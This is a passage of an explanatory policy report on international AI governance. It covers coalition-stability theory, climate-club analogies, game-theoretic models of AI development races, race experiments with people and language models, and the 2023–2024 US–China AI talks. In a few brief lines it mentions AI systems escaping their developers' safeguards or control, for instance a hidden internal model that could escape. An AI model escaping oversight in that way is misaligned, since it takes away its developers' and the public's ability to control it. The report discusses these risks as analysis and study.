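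A state acting alone increases its contribution until another unit would cost more than it returns to that state, which happens at q = b/c. The n members of a coalition also count the benefit to one another, so each contributes q = nb/c. If one member leaves, it goes back to b/c, and the n − 1 that remain reduce their contributions to (n − 1)b/c. In units of b²/c, the member's payoffs are:

- If it stays: n²/2 − n + N
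- If it leaves: n² − 3n + N + 3/2
- Gain from staying: −(n − 1)(n − 3)/2

The gain from staying is 1/2 in a coalition of two, zero in a coalition of three and −3/2 in a coalition of four, and it keeps falling as the coalition grows. The largest stable coalition is therefore three, and even there a member is indifferent between staying and leaving. This limit is the same for five states or two hundred, because N does not appear in the last formula. It also does not depend on how serious the problem is.

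What the coalition achieves depends a great deal on N. The table gives total contributions in units of b/c.

| Number of states that matter | No agreement | A coalition of three | All states cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 11 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 106 | 10,000 |

With three states, the stable coalition includes everyone and achieves all of the possible improvement from cooperation. With ten, it achieves about 7 percent of the possible improvement. Compared with no agreement, each member gains 2 units and each outsider gains 6.

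Nordhaus finds a similar result when several coalitions can form at once. Ten identical countries then divide into five pairs, which doubles the average carbon price, but only to a fifth of the optimal level. If countries differ in size, the largest joins the second largest, the third largest joins the fourth, and so on. Nordhaus suggests that the United States and China might have formed such a pair with their 2014 climate announcement.

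The result is encouraging for AI as long as only two or three states can cause or prevent the harm. A pact between them could hold without outside enforcement and achieve most of what a universal treaty would. The same pact would do little about a danger that a dozen states contribute to, and adding members would make it less stable.

The number three is only a rough guide. Kovac and Schmidt observe in *Simple dynamic climate cooperation model* that many real environmental agreements have a substantial number of members, which economists have struggled to explain. One possible reason is that real countries are not identical. When their costs and benefits differ enough, larger coalitions can be stable, especially if the countries that gain most pay the others.

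Payments can also break up a coalition, as Nordhaus shows with three regions that share a gain of 300. If a majority decides the split, two regions can replace an equal division of 100 each with one that gives them 110 each and leaves the third 80. The third can then offer one of them more than 110, so no division is final.

Cooperation also depends on the parties' expectations. Karp (2018) points out that optimistic and pessimistic beliefs can both fit the same economic facts, and that politics and conversations before the negotiation determine which the parties hold.

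The theory is also limited by its assumption that contributions add up. Caparros and Finus (2016) note that research on environmental agreements has covered only this case. When safety depends on whichever participant makes the least effort, free-riding is much less of a problem, and identical states would mainly need to coordinate. The limit of three therefore applies best to work that accumulates, such as safety research, and less well to keeping dangerous systems secure.

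### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus wanted a coalition of many more than three members. He defines a club as a voluntary group that shares the costs of something with the features of a public good, and he gives four conditions for its success. The members must have something to share, and each must gain more than it pays in dues. Members must be able to exclude or penalize outsiders at low cost to themselves, and no member should want to leave.

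Nordhaus proposes a trade penalty, so that members would not have to punish a polluter by polluting more themselves. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Economists find that a small tariff usually benefits the country that imposes it if the other side does not retaliate, so members would want to carry out the threat.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China, India, Russia and Japan. The model combines the costs of cutting emissions with the damage from climate change and the effects of tariffs on trade. He tried 44 combinations of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, which ranged from zero to 10 percent. For each combination, a computer program started with an initial group of members and repeatedly picked regions at random, letting them join or leave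 if they would all gain. A club counted as stable when no set of regions could gain by joining or leaving together.

No region joined the club in any of the runs without a tariff. The United States, for example, would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club with a carbon price of $25 and the other rich countries already in it. With a 4 percent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside.

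| Carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if every region joins | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | Every region joins at low tariffs |
| $25 | 18% | Every region joins at tariffs of about 2 percent or more |
| $50 | 36% | Over 90 percent of the possible gains at tariffs of 5 percent or more |
| $100 | 72% | Some regions stay out even at 10 percent |

The club fails at $100 because it demands more of its members without raising the penalty for staying out. To join the $25 club, a large country has to raise the price it would charge on its own from $2.50 to $25, but to join the $100 club it has to go from $10 to $100. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty. A modest reward might persuade a state to report accidents, but persuading it to stop training its best models would take a far larger one.

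Nordhaus also started the model with the countries that had accepted binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, which had no penalty for non-members. The coalition collapsed every time. Across the combinations that included a tariff, an average of 68 percent of regions joined. The European Union joined in 83 percent of cases, China in 63 percent and South Africa, whose economy emits a lot of carbon for its size, in 45 percent.

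These numbers depend on the generous assumption that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus would have governments amend trade law to forbid retaliation. He presents the club as an extended example rather than a draft treaty, and warns that it could damage the trading system. The model also leaves out catastrophes that begin at a threshold, which is a serious gap for anyone applying it to AI, where the main fear is a catastrophe of this kind. Nordhaus suspects that with a threshold many different combinations of countries could keep the world safe, and that a coalition might survive one departure but not several countries entering and leaving.

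### The case for minilateralism, and the objections

Nordhaus leaves open whether a club should begin with a large conference or with a few countries that later invite the rest. Naím had already argued in *Minilateralism* for beginning with a few. By his account, the last successful worldwide trade agreement dated from 1994 and the last significant one on nuclear proliferation from 1995. He thought the right number depended on the problem. Twenty countries produced 75 percent of greenhouse gases, and the members of the G20, a forum of rich and developing economies, made up 85 percent of the world economy. He put the number at 21 for nuclear proliferation and about a dozen for African poverty.

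Others reached similar views about climate cooperation. Falkner (2015) cites David Victor, who praised agreements built around the core interests of fewer countries, and Anthony Brenton, who wanted a small group of "Climate Great Powers" to bargain together.

Naím counts the countries whose conduct matters but does not explain what would keep them cooperating. His twenty large polluters are far above the limit of three in Barrett's model. If the theory is roughly right, they would have nearly the same free-riding problem as two hundred countries, unless they could penalize those that stayed out.

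Kahler's account of small and large numbers shows that small groups have often worked within universal institutions rather than in place of them. After 1945, the United States favored general principles over bilateral deals because it believed such deals gave the strong too much leverage over the weak. The terms for joining the new institutions were easy enough for poorer countries to hope to take part. But inside these institutions, the large powers often did the main bargaining among themselves. Kahler's cases include world trade talks, the law of the sea and the protection of the ozone layer. On ozone, the big industrial users moved first, and by 1989 only fourteen developing countries had joined the Montreal Protocol.

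Critics usually object that small groups are unfair. A climate deal among large polluters could exclude the Maldives, which rising seas threaten more than most countries. Carnegie Council's *Is Multilateralism Dead* (2013) gives the supporters' reply, that an undemocratic deal on such a problem is better than none. Naím expected the objection and answered that a deal should be open to any country willing to follow its rules. That helps countries that want to join but gives them no say in the rules.

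Lawyers have raised a related concern about legality, which *Debating "Minilateralism"* (Opinio Juris, 2009) argued that Naím and his early critics had all but ignored. Krisch (2013), in *From Consent to Consultation*, finds that informal decisions by a few states are faster and more flexible but create hierarchy, and that states increasingly make them outside international law. Consultation and representation make up for part of the missing consent. An AI pact could also consult non-members before setting standards that affect them.

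Small groups may also compete with universal bodies and with one another. In *Multilateralism and Minilateralism as Global Governance Mechanisms*, Polulyakh thinks this competition could push older institutions to reform or discourage states from taking part in them. Polulyakh recommends linking small groups to the larger institutions, choosing members more carefully and representing absent countries indirectly. Lim (2025) warns the major powers against forming rival blocs, which would raise the risk of war.

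Small groups also need members that are willing to contribute. Quah (2026) argues that rivalry between the United States and China only partly explains the decline of cooperation, and also blames the advanced economies for pulling back from supplying global public goods. If so, a group of leading states may be small enough to cooperate and still choose not to.

### What an AI club could offer or withhold

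Advanced chips are the most obvious benefit an AI club could reserve for its members, since a lab without them falls behind. Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, denying chips directly slows an outsider's AI development, even if the outsider never joins. But offering chips as a reward for joining would increase the number of states able to build dangerous systems. Members would also lose sales by refusing outsiders, and they could not take back chips already delivered.

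Cloud computing, which lets customers use chips in somebody else's data center, is easier to make conditional. A provider can set rules for large training runs and cut off a customer that breaks them, so a government that cares about its independence may refuse the offer. Leading labs can similarly cut off access to their models at any time, but the strength of that threat depends on how much better their models are than the best open-weight one.

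Market access comes closest to the climate club. Members could let foreign labs sell AI services to their businesses and citizens only if the labs met the club's safety rules. This would put pressure on companies as well as governments, and more so with each country that joined. Members would lose little if their own companies offered good substitutes, but they would then also be tempted to write safety rules that protected those companies from competition.

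Security information is valuable to members, but the club would often be wrong to withhold it from outsiders. A state that never learns how a model escaped its safeguards elsewhere may repeat the mistake, and the harm could reach members. Such warnings should go to everyone who can use them. The club could reserve more sensitive material for members, such as technical details that would help an attacker or make a model more capable.

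Some of these benefits would probably attract countries that buy most of their AI from abroad. They need chips and models, have little hope of leading in AI, and would give up little by accepting limits on the most advanced training. A club of leading states could therefore add these countries as members, provided the leaders had first agreed among themselves.

### When the two main members are rivals

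Exclusion is much less useful for reaching or keeping that first agreement. A member that leaves a club of fifteen faces fourteen others, but a member that leaves a club of two faces only one, and the club no longer exists. A tariff or chip ban imposed by the remaining state is then ordinary retaliation, and the other state can respond in kind. Nordhaus's result depends on assuming no such response.

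A state also cannot threaten to withhold what it does not provide. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so excluding China from a chip club would change little. The United States could instead offer to relax the restrictions, but if the agreement failed, China would keep the chips it had received and could use them to catch up. The United States would therefore be reluctant to make the offer, and China would have reason to doubt that it would last. The longer the restrictions continue, the more reason China has to make its own chips, which would reduce the value of any later offer.

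The models of Barrett and Nordhaus also assume that each state cares only about its own gains and losses, whereas rivals care about the gap between their gains. Suppose two states can each contribute 1 unit, and every unit contributed yields 0.6 to each state. If both contribute, each gains 0.2, but neither moves ahead of the other. A government that cared only about its lead would see no benefit in the pact, while one that feared a shared disaster would see a clear one.

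Two rivals therefore have to rely mainly on reciprocity, with each holding back as long as the other does. Barrett's result for two countries shows that this can work without club benefits, but each rival must be able to detect a violation in time to respond.

The two might instead form separate clubs, each with its own chips, cloud services and markets. Schelling shows that two coalitions of equal size, acting as blocs, can face any of four situations. Restraint may be best for each bloc whatever the other does, or only if the other also holds back. Each may prefer to do the opposite of the other, so that one holds back and the other benefits. Or neither may want to hold back on its own, although both would be better off if both did. In that last case, forming two clubs would reduce the number of negotiating parties to two but would not solve the original problem between them.

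## Models of a race between a few AI developers, 2013 to 2026

In the models of Barrett and Nordhaus, a state that contributes to a shared good gives up some money and can change its mind later, whereas a developer that slows down in an AI race may also lose its lead permanently. Philosophers and economists have modeled this problem since 2013, and a few researchers have studied it in experiments.

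### The starting point

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's success as much as its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

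Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth es. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if it wins, and since it wins with probability 1/n, that cost is ε/n. The two effects balance when

s = µ/(en),

and the teams choose complete safety if µ is at least en. At this point they are in equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. More teams or more enmity make the equilibrium less safe. A higher µ makes it safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

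Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

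Information makes the race more dangerous in this model because teams use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to compensate. A leader that can see a rival close behind also cuts its precautions, choosing a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rivals' have neither of these reasons to take risks.

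Adding teams or information can sometimes lower the risk. If µ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. If µ is 1 and two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent when each knows both.

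The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so none can slow down in response to a rival that does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could move the teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, but they do not model such an agreement. In later models, the race unfolds over time, developers can react to each other, and safety research advances alongside capability.

### Why a shared disaster may not stop a race

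*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) summarizes a 2025 model by Tan in which developers do not hold back, even though they would all suffer from a disaster.

Suppose building an AI costs 1, the prize is worth 2, and there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each side loses 10. Without a disaster, the leader gets 80 percent of the prize and the follower 20 percent. On average the leader loses 0.56 and the follower loses 0.64. The expected loss from the disaster is the same for both, so it doesn't affect which position a side prefers. Both would be better off if nobody built the AI, but each would still rather lead than follow. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "Suicide Region".

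The trap depends on each side expecting the other to go ahead regardless. If one side's restraint would lead the other to hold back too, the choice is between racing and a joint pause, and the full risk of disaster counts against racing.

### Two firms that can choose their speed

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when two profit-seeking firms would make that choice without a government forcing them. They published it in September 2026, soon after several heads of American labs endorsed pacing, which means deliberately letting AI capability grow only as fast as safety work advances.

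At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the fastest it can go). The safety threshold, above which the frontier becomes dangerous, advances at a constant speed g, which is between 0 and 1 and which the firms cannot change. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at a rate of

exp(αA − βB), with α > β > 0.

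A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. When both go at full speed, each firm's profit grows at a rate of α − β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare a racing strategy, in which a firm always goes at full speed, with a pacing strategy. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind goes at full speed, while the leader may race a little further but then waits for its rival or for safety research to catch up. Two firms that are level on the threshold advance together at speed g.

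The result depends on the effective hazard, the constant risk at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the real, changing risk.

- **Below (1 − g)(α − β):** Racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. Either firm would gain by breaking away.
- **From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α:** Both strategies are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- **Above (1 − g)α:** Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

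The two limits differ because a rival's speed lowers a firm's profits. When both firms slow from full speed to g, each gives up growth of (1 − g)α but gets back (1 − g)β because its rival is slower too. A leader that slows down alone gets nothing back, so slowing is worthwhile for it only if the danger is greater.

An agreement would be most useful between the two limits, where both firms would earn more by pacing and neither would want to break the agreement if it expected the other to keep it. Below the lower limit, a promise to pace would need an outside enforcer.

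### An example with constant risk

Suppose that the risk of disaster is λ a year at any distance above the threshold, and that both firms start level on it. Let r be the rate at which they discount future profits. For every dollar of current yearly profit, the two joint paths are worth

- Joint racing: 1/(r + λ − (α − β))
- Joint pacing: 1/(r − g(α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), whatever the discount rate. If safety research advances at half of the firms' top speed (g = 0.5) and joint racing raises profits by about 10 percent a year (α − β = 0.1), the threshold is a risk of 5 percent a year. With that risk and a discount rate of 15 percent, both paths are worth $10. If the risk rises to 8 percent a year, racing is worth $7.70 and pacing is still worth $10.

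The 5 percent figure comes from comparing both firms racing with both firms pacing, so it is only part of the boundary between the two. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, racing remains an equilibrium until the risk reaches 15 percent a year. Between 5 and 15 percent, two firms that each expect the other to race will race, although both would prefer that neither did.

Even 5 percent a year is a lot of danger, since it adds up to about 39 percent over ten years. The firms tolerate it because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also counted the losses to society. Governments have more reason than companies to count those losses, which is an argument for states making the agreement.

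Faster safety research also helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower limit falls from 5 to 2 percent and the upper limit from 15 to 6 percent. Safety research protects people directly, and it also reduces what a firm gives up by slowing down, because a paced firm can move faster.

Starting late can make pacing impossible, because the firms would first have to pause until safety research caught up, and they would remain in danger while they waited. In the example with a risk of 8 percent, two evenly matched firms will pause only if the frontier is less than about 1.1 years of full-speed development above the threshold. Closing that gap would take a pause of up to 2.3 years. If the gap is larger, both firms would rather keep racing.

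### When rivals cannot see each other's progress

Labs often use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival can see it. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races.

Between the two limits, pacing can now last only if the lag is short enough. In the example, the lag can be at most about one year when the risk is 6 percent and about three years when it is 8 percent. Above the upper limit, pacing is possible at any lag, but joint racing is possible too. Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by placing an outside evaluator inside each lab, and name METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

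They also assume that a hidden model earns no profit and creates no risk until it is released. This is doubtful because a hidden model can speed up its developer's research and could escape the developer's control. The result may therefore understate the danger of secret development.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two firms that cannot restart development once they stop. The risk of disaster comes from developing more advanced systems, so it ends when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the yearly risk of disaster equals the percentage by which another year of progress would raise a firm's profits if its rival stood still.

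If the news travels slowly, a firm that stops first falls behind and still faces the risk its rival is creating. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain.

Faster detection can occasionally make things worse. If each firm suspects that the other will never stop, and detection is quick, a firm loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped, so each prefers to stop second. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once, although even faster detection restores it. When trust is very low, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

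Most of these results support openness, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals usually makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because a team that chooses once can only cut its precautions when it learns that a rival is close, while a firm that can keep adjusting its speed can reward restraint and respond to cheating. Monitoring is therefore more likely to help if the parties have already agreed on how to respond to what they find.

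Kapelko argues that agreements are easier to enforce when there are few labs. Each lab can identify its possible partners and see when one breaks an agreement, and a cheater will probably need the same partners again. Kapelko cites research on diamond dealers and on the Maghribi traders of the medieval Mediterranean, who relied on a similar threat to exclude cheaters.

The argument is part of a proposal for a "matchmaker", a regulator that would arrange for labs to share data and computing power, and would charge them a fee to fund safety research. A lab that bypassed the matchmaker would save its half of one fee but could lose all its future deals. Kapelko acknowledges that having only a few labs does not remove the cost of negotiating and verifying each deal. The sharing would also speed up AI development, and the scheme would backfire if too much of the research it paid for made models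 more capable.

Having only a few developers helps labs notice broken deals more than it helps them detect hidden training. A lab will notice if its partner stops sending data, but having only one or two rivals does not let it see inside their data centers.

### When states would prefer a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states that must either pause or race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. They assume racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. The choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how certain the states are about what it takes to build superintelligence, and C, the harm from losing control of it. They measure C relative to the value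 of a safe win, which they set at 1.

Depending on these quantities, the states are in one of four "worlds":

- **Safe Harmony:** Both states pause.
- **Trust:** Each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects a race.
- **Subversion:** The leading state pauses, but the one behind races to overtake it.
- **Preemption:** Both states race.

In a simplified case, two states are equally capable, and one that races while the other pauses always wins. If the winner takes everything, a joint pause gives each state an even chance of an eventual safe win, worth 0.5. A state that breaks the pause can expect 0.85 − 0.15C. A state will therefore keep the pause if C is at least about 2.3, meaning that losing control would be more than twice as bad as winning would be good. If the loser still gets half the value of a win, the joint pause is worth 0.75, and C needs to be only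 about 0.7.

Sharing the benefits of AI could therefore make a moratorium acceptable to states that are not especially afraid of AI. But in this simplified case, a state that expects its rival to race will race too, however large C is, because pausing alone would not prevent the disaster. This is the Trust world, in which states that fear AI also need some confidence in each other before they will pause.

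Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited, but argue that it is growing. They cite expert statements, government actions and opinion polls as signs that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. In the model, the beliefs of the leaders in Washington and Beijing determine C, and these signs are weak evidence of those beliefs.

The two sides may also disagree about the risk. In the constant-risk example, suppose one firm believes the risk is 8 percent a year and the other believes it is 3 percent. The more worried firm values joint racing at $7.70 and the less worried firm values it at $12.50, while both value joint pacing at $10. The less worried firm will refuse to pace or will break its promise, even if its rival is right about the danger. The less worried party therefore limits what the two can agree to, unless the other can offer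 it something in return.

### Experiments with people and language models

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple two-player race. Participants recruited online each played a company developing a technology. In every round, the two players simultaneously chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also brought a higher immediate reward, earning 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

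A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, but might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent that was fixed for each pair.

The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. The data did not support the main predictions, which Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People took as many risks when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. Their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

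A later, exploratory analysis found that players responded to their rivals' choices. Among players who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice rose slightly with each step of lead.

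The response to rivals matters more for agreements. It suggests that people reciprocate in a race, as a pact without outside enforcement requires, but also that one player's carelessness can lead others to be careless. The experiment did not test whether players hold back when a danger is shared, because a setback hurt only the player who took the risk. It also does not show whether governments or company boards would behave like individuals playing for small sums.

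*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the race with language models as the players and extended it to up to five companies. In the first five rounds of the two-player version, people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

Two OpenAI models played the larger races. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither became steadily less safe as the group grew. But Pham and colleagues warn that these results do not isolate the effect of group size, because adding companies also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. They also had no matching two-player races for comparison.

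It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail, it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but could work out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. In a separate test of other models, telling them to play a bold character instead of a cautious one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Because the models' behavior depended so heavily on their instructions, it is a poor guide to what rival states or labs would do.

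### More than two developers

Most of these models have two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this by noting that few places have the computing power and talent to build superintelligence. Assuming two players is reasonable for states, but the United States alone has several leading labs.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares races with different numbers of labs. Its model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Reaching the second stage earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

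Gan bases the starting numbers on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which three labs finish the period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
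| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by a large enough amount. With N racing labs, that amount is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. It is 5.0 percent for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. Under a common rule it is only r, or 0.25 percent, since slowing every lab equally does not change who wins.

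Gan divides a fixed total hazard among the labs, so the risk in the table rises with N only because the labs race faster. If each lab instead adds its own fixed hazard, a lab may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

One lab's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as a common rule does. If one of three labs nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of computing power they devote to such research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. A voluntary pledge by all three would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

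Safety requirements without a speed limit also have a limited effect. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the labs would race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent. The White House accord of September 2026, which six AI and chip companies signed, does not restrict speed, so Gan expects no slowdown from it.

Gan finds one other way to slow the race, which is for every lab to publish its findings on capability immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, however, labs publish late and incompletely, and publication would also help foreign rivals and careless developers. It could therefore reduce the danger from the leaders but increase it from everyone else.

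These numbers illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the common rule reduces it to about 4 percent, a much smaller gain. The labs in Gan's model also choose a fixed level of research and cannot respond if a rival changes course, which removes the main reason for keeping a pledge. In *Racing to Ruin*, the limit on how far firms go holds for any number of firms, if all of them see immediately when one stops. A third or fourth member may therefore do less harm to an agreement if the members can watch one another closely.

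The risk in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* depends only on the frontier. If a third developer outside the agreement is equally advanced and keeps racing, members that slow down lose profits without making anyone safer. If the outsider is behind, the members' slowdown lets it catch up sooner. An outsider at full speed would close a seven-month gap in 14 months if the members held themselves to half speed.

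## The first United States–China talks and the statement on nuclear weapons, 2023 to 2025

In one of the scenarios that Roussel and colleagues describe, a state will pause only if it expects its rival to pause too. American and Chinese officials had little basis for that expectation, because they did not hold formal talks on AI until 2024. By the end of that year, the two governments had held one meeting on AI and agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons.

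### The Woodside meeting

President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met on November 15, 2023, in Woodside, California. Earlier that year, the American military had shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and China's leaders had suspended official contacts. Relations recovered through long private meetings between Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which interviewed 33 former Biden officials.

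Days before the summit, the South China Morning Post reported that the presidents would pledge to ban AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. The China specialist Bonnie Glaser said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) that the White House wanted to discuss limiting AI in the command of nuclear weapons.

The presidents agreed only to set up talks, which the White House said would address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. The Chinese government's summary of the meeting was vaguer. *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) notes that it listed AI among subjects, such as drug control, on which the governments should cooperate through new or existing channels. But *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua,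 confirms that both sides had agreed to the talks.

Huang and colleagues advised Washington not to aim mainly for a binding agreement. They expected each country's own regulations to do more for safety than a treaty between the two, and thought officials should first learn how the other side's rules worked. They also warned that several Chinese ministries were promoting different approaches to AI, and that it was unclear which ministry would lead China's AI diplomacy.

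The Woodside talks achieved more on drug control than on AI because the two sides made a trade on drugs. The United States wanted China to stop exporting the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and in return lifted sanctions on a Chinese police laboratory. American officials told the Carnegie Endowment that the Chinese officials needed to show their superiors that China had received something. Exports of the chemicals then fell noticeably. On AI, Xi wanted the United States to loosen its export controls, which Biden was not willing to do.

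### The promise of 2022

The nuclear pledge American officials had hoped for was already US policy. In July 2022, the United States, Britain and France submitted *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In it, they promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. They described this as long-standing policy, and the paper created no legal duty. It also condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its nuclear threats, so Russia was unlikely to endorse it.

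The United States then tried to bring in more countries. Sullivan proposed that the nuclear powers agree to keep "a human in the loop" for the command and use of their weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. In February 2023, the State Department put the three-power promise into a draft declaration on military AI, which it invited all countries to support.

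The promise was missing from the final declaration that November. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* quotes the American official Bonnie Jenkins, who said that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed much more discussion and that the US government did not want it to become a "stumbling block". It is not clear which countries had objected. About 53 countries had endorsed the declaration by May 2024, but China was not among them.

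Lawfare offers two reasons why China may have refused a joint pledge at Woodside. The United States had already bound itself, so unlike in the fentanyl deal, it would have given up nothing in exchange for China's promise. China may also have valued the idea less because a rival proposed it, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation.

### The Geneva talks

In April 2024, Wang and the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, agreed to hold the promised AI talks within weeks. American officials tried to keep expectations low. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024) reports that they wanted to hear how China saw the risks and to open a channel of communication. They said they did not want a joint statement or cooperation on frontier research, and would not negotiate over American technology controls.

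The delegations met in Geneva on May 14. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither side listed anyone from its defense ministry, although the Americans hoped for a promise about nuclear weapons.

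Each government published its own account:

- **The American account:** The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) describes a "candid and constructive" discussion of each country's approach to AI safety. The American side stressed that AI had to be safe, secure and trustworthy, and raised concerns about its misuse, "including by the PRC", the People's Republic of China. Watson gave no examples.
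- **The Chinese account:** In the Chinese government's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the Chinese side called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, and objected to American "restrictions and repression". It added that both sides recognized AI's opportunities and risks and would carry out what their presidents had agreed at Woodside.

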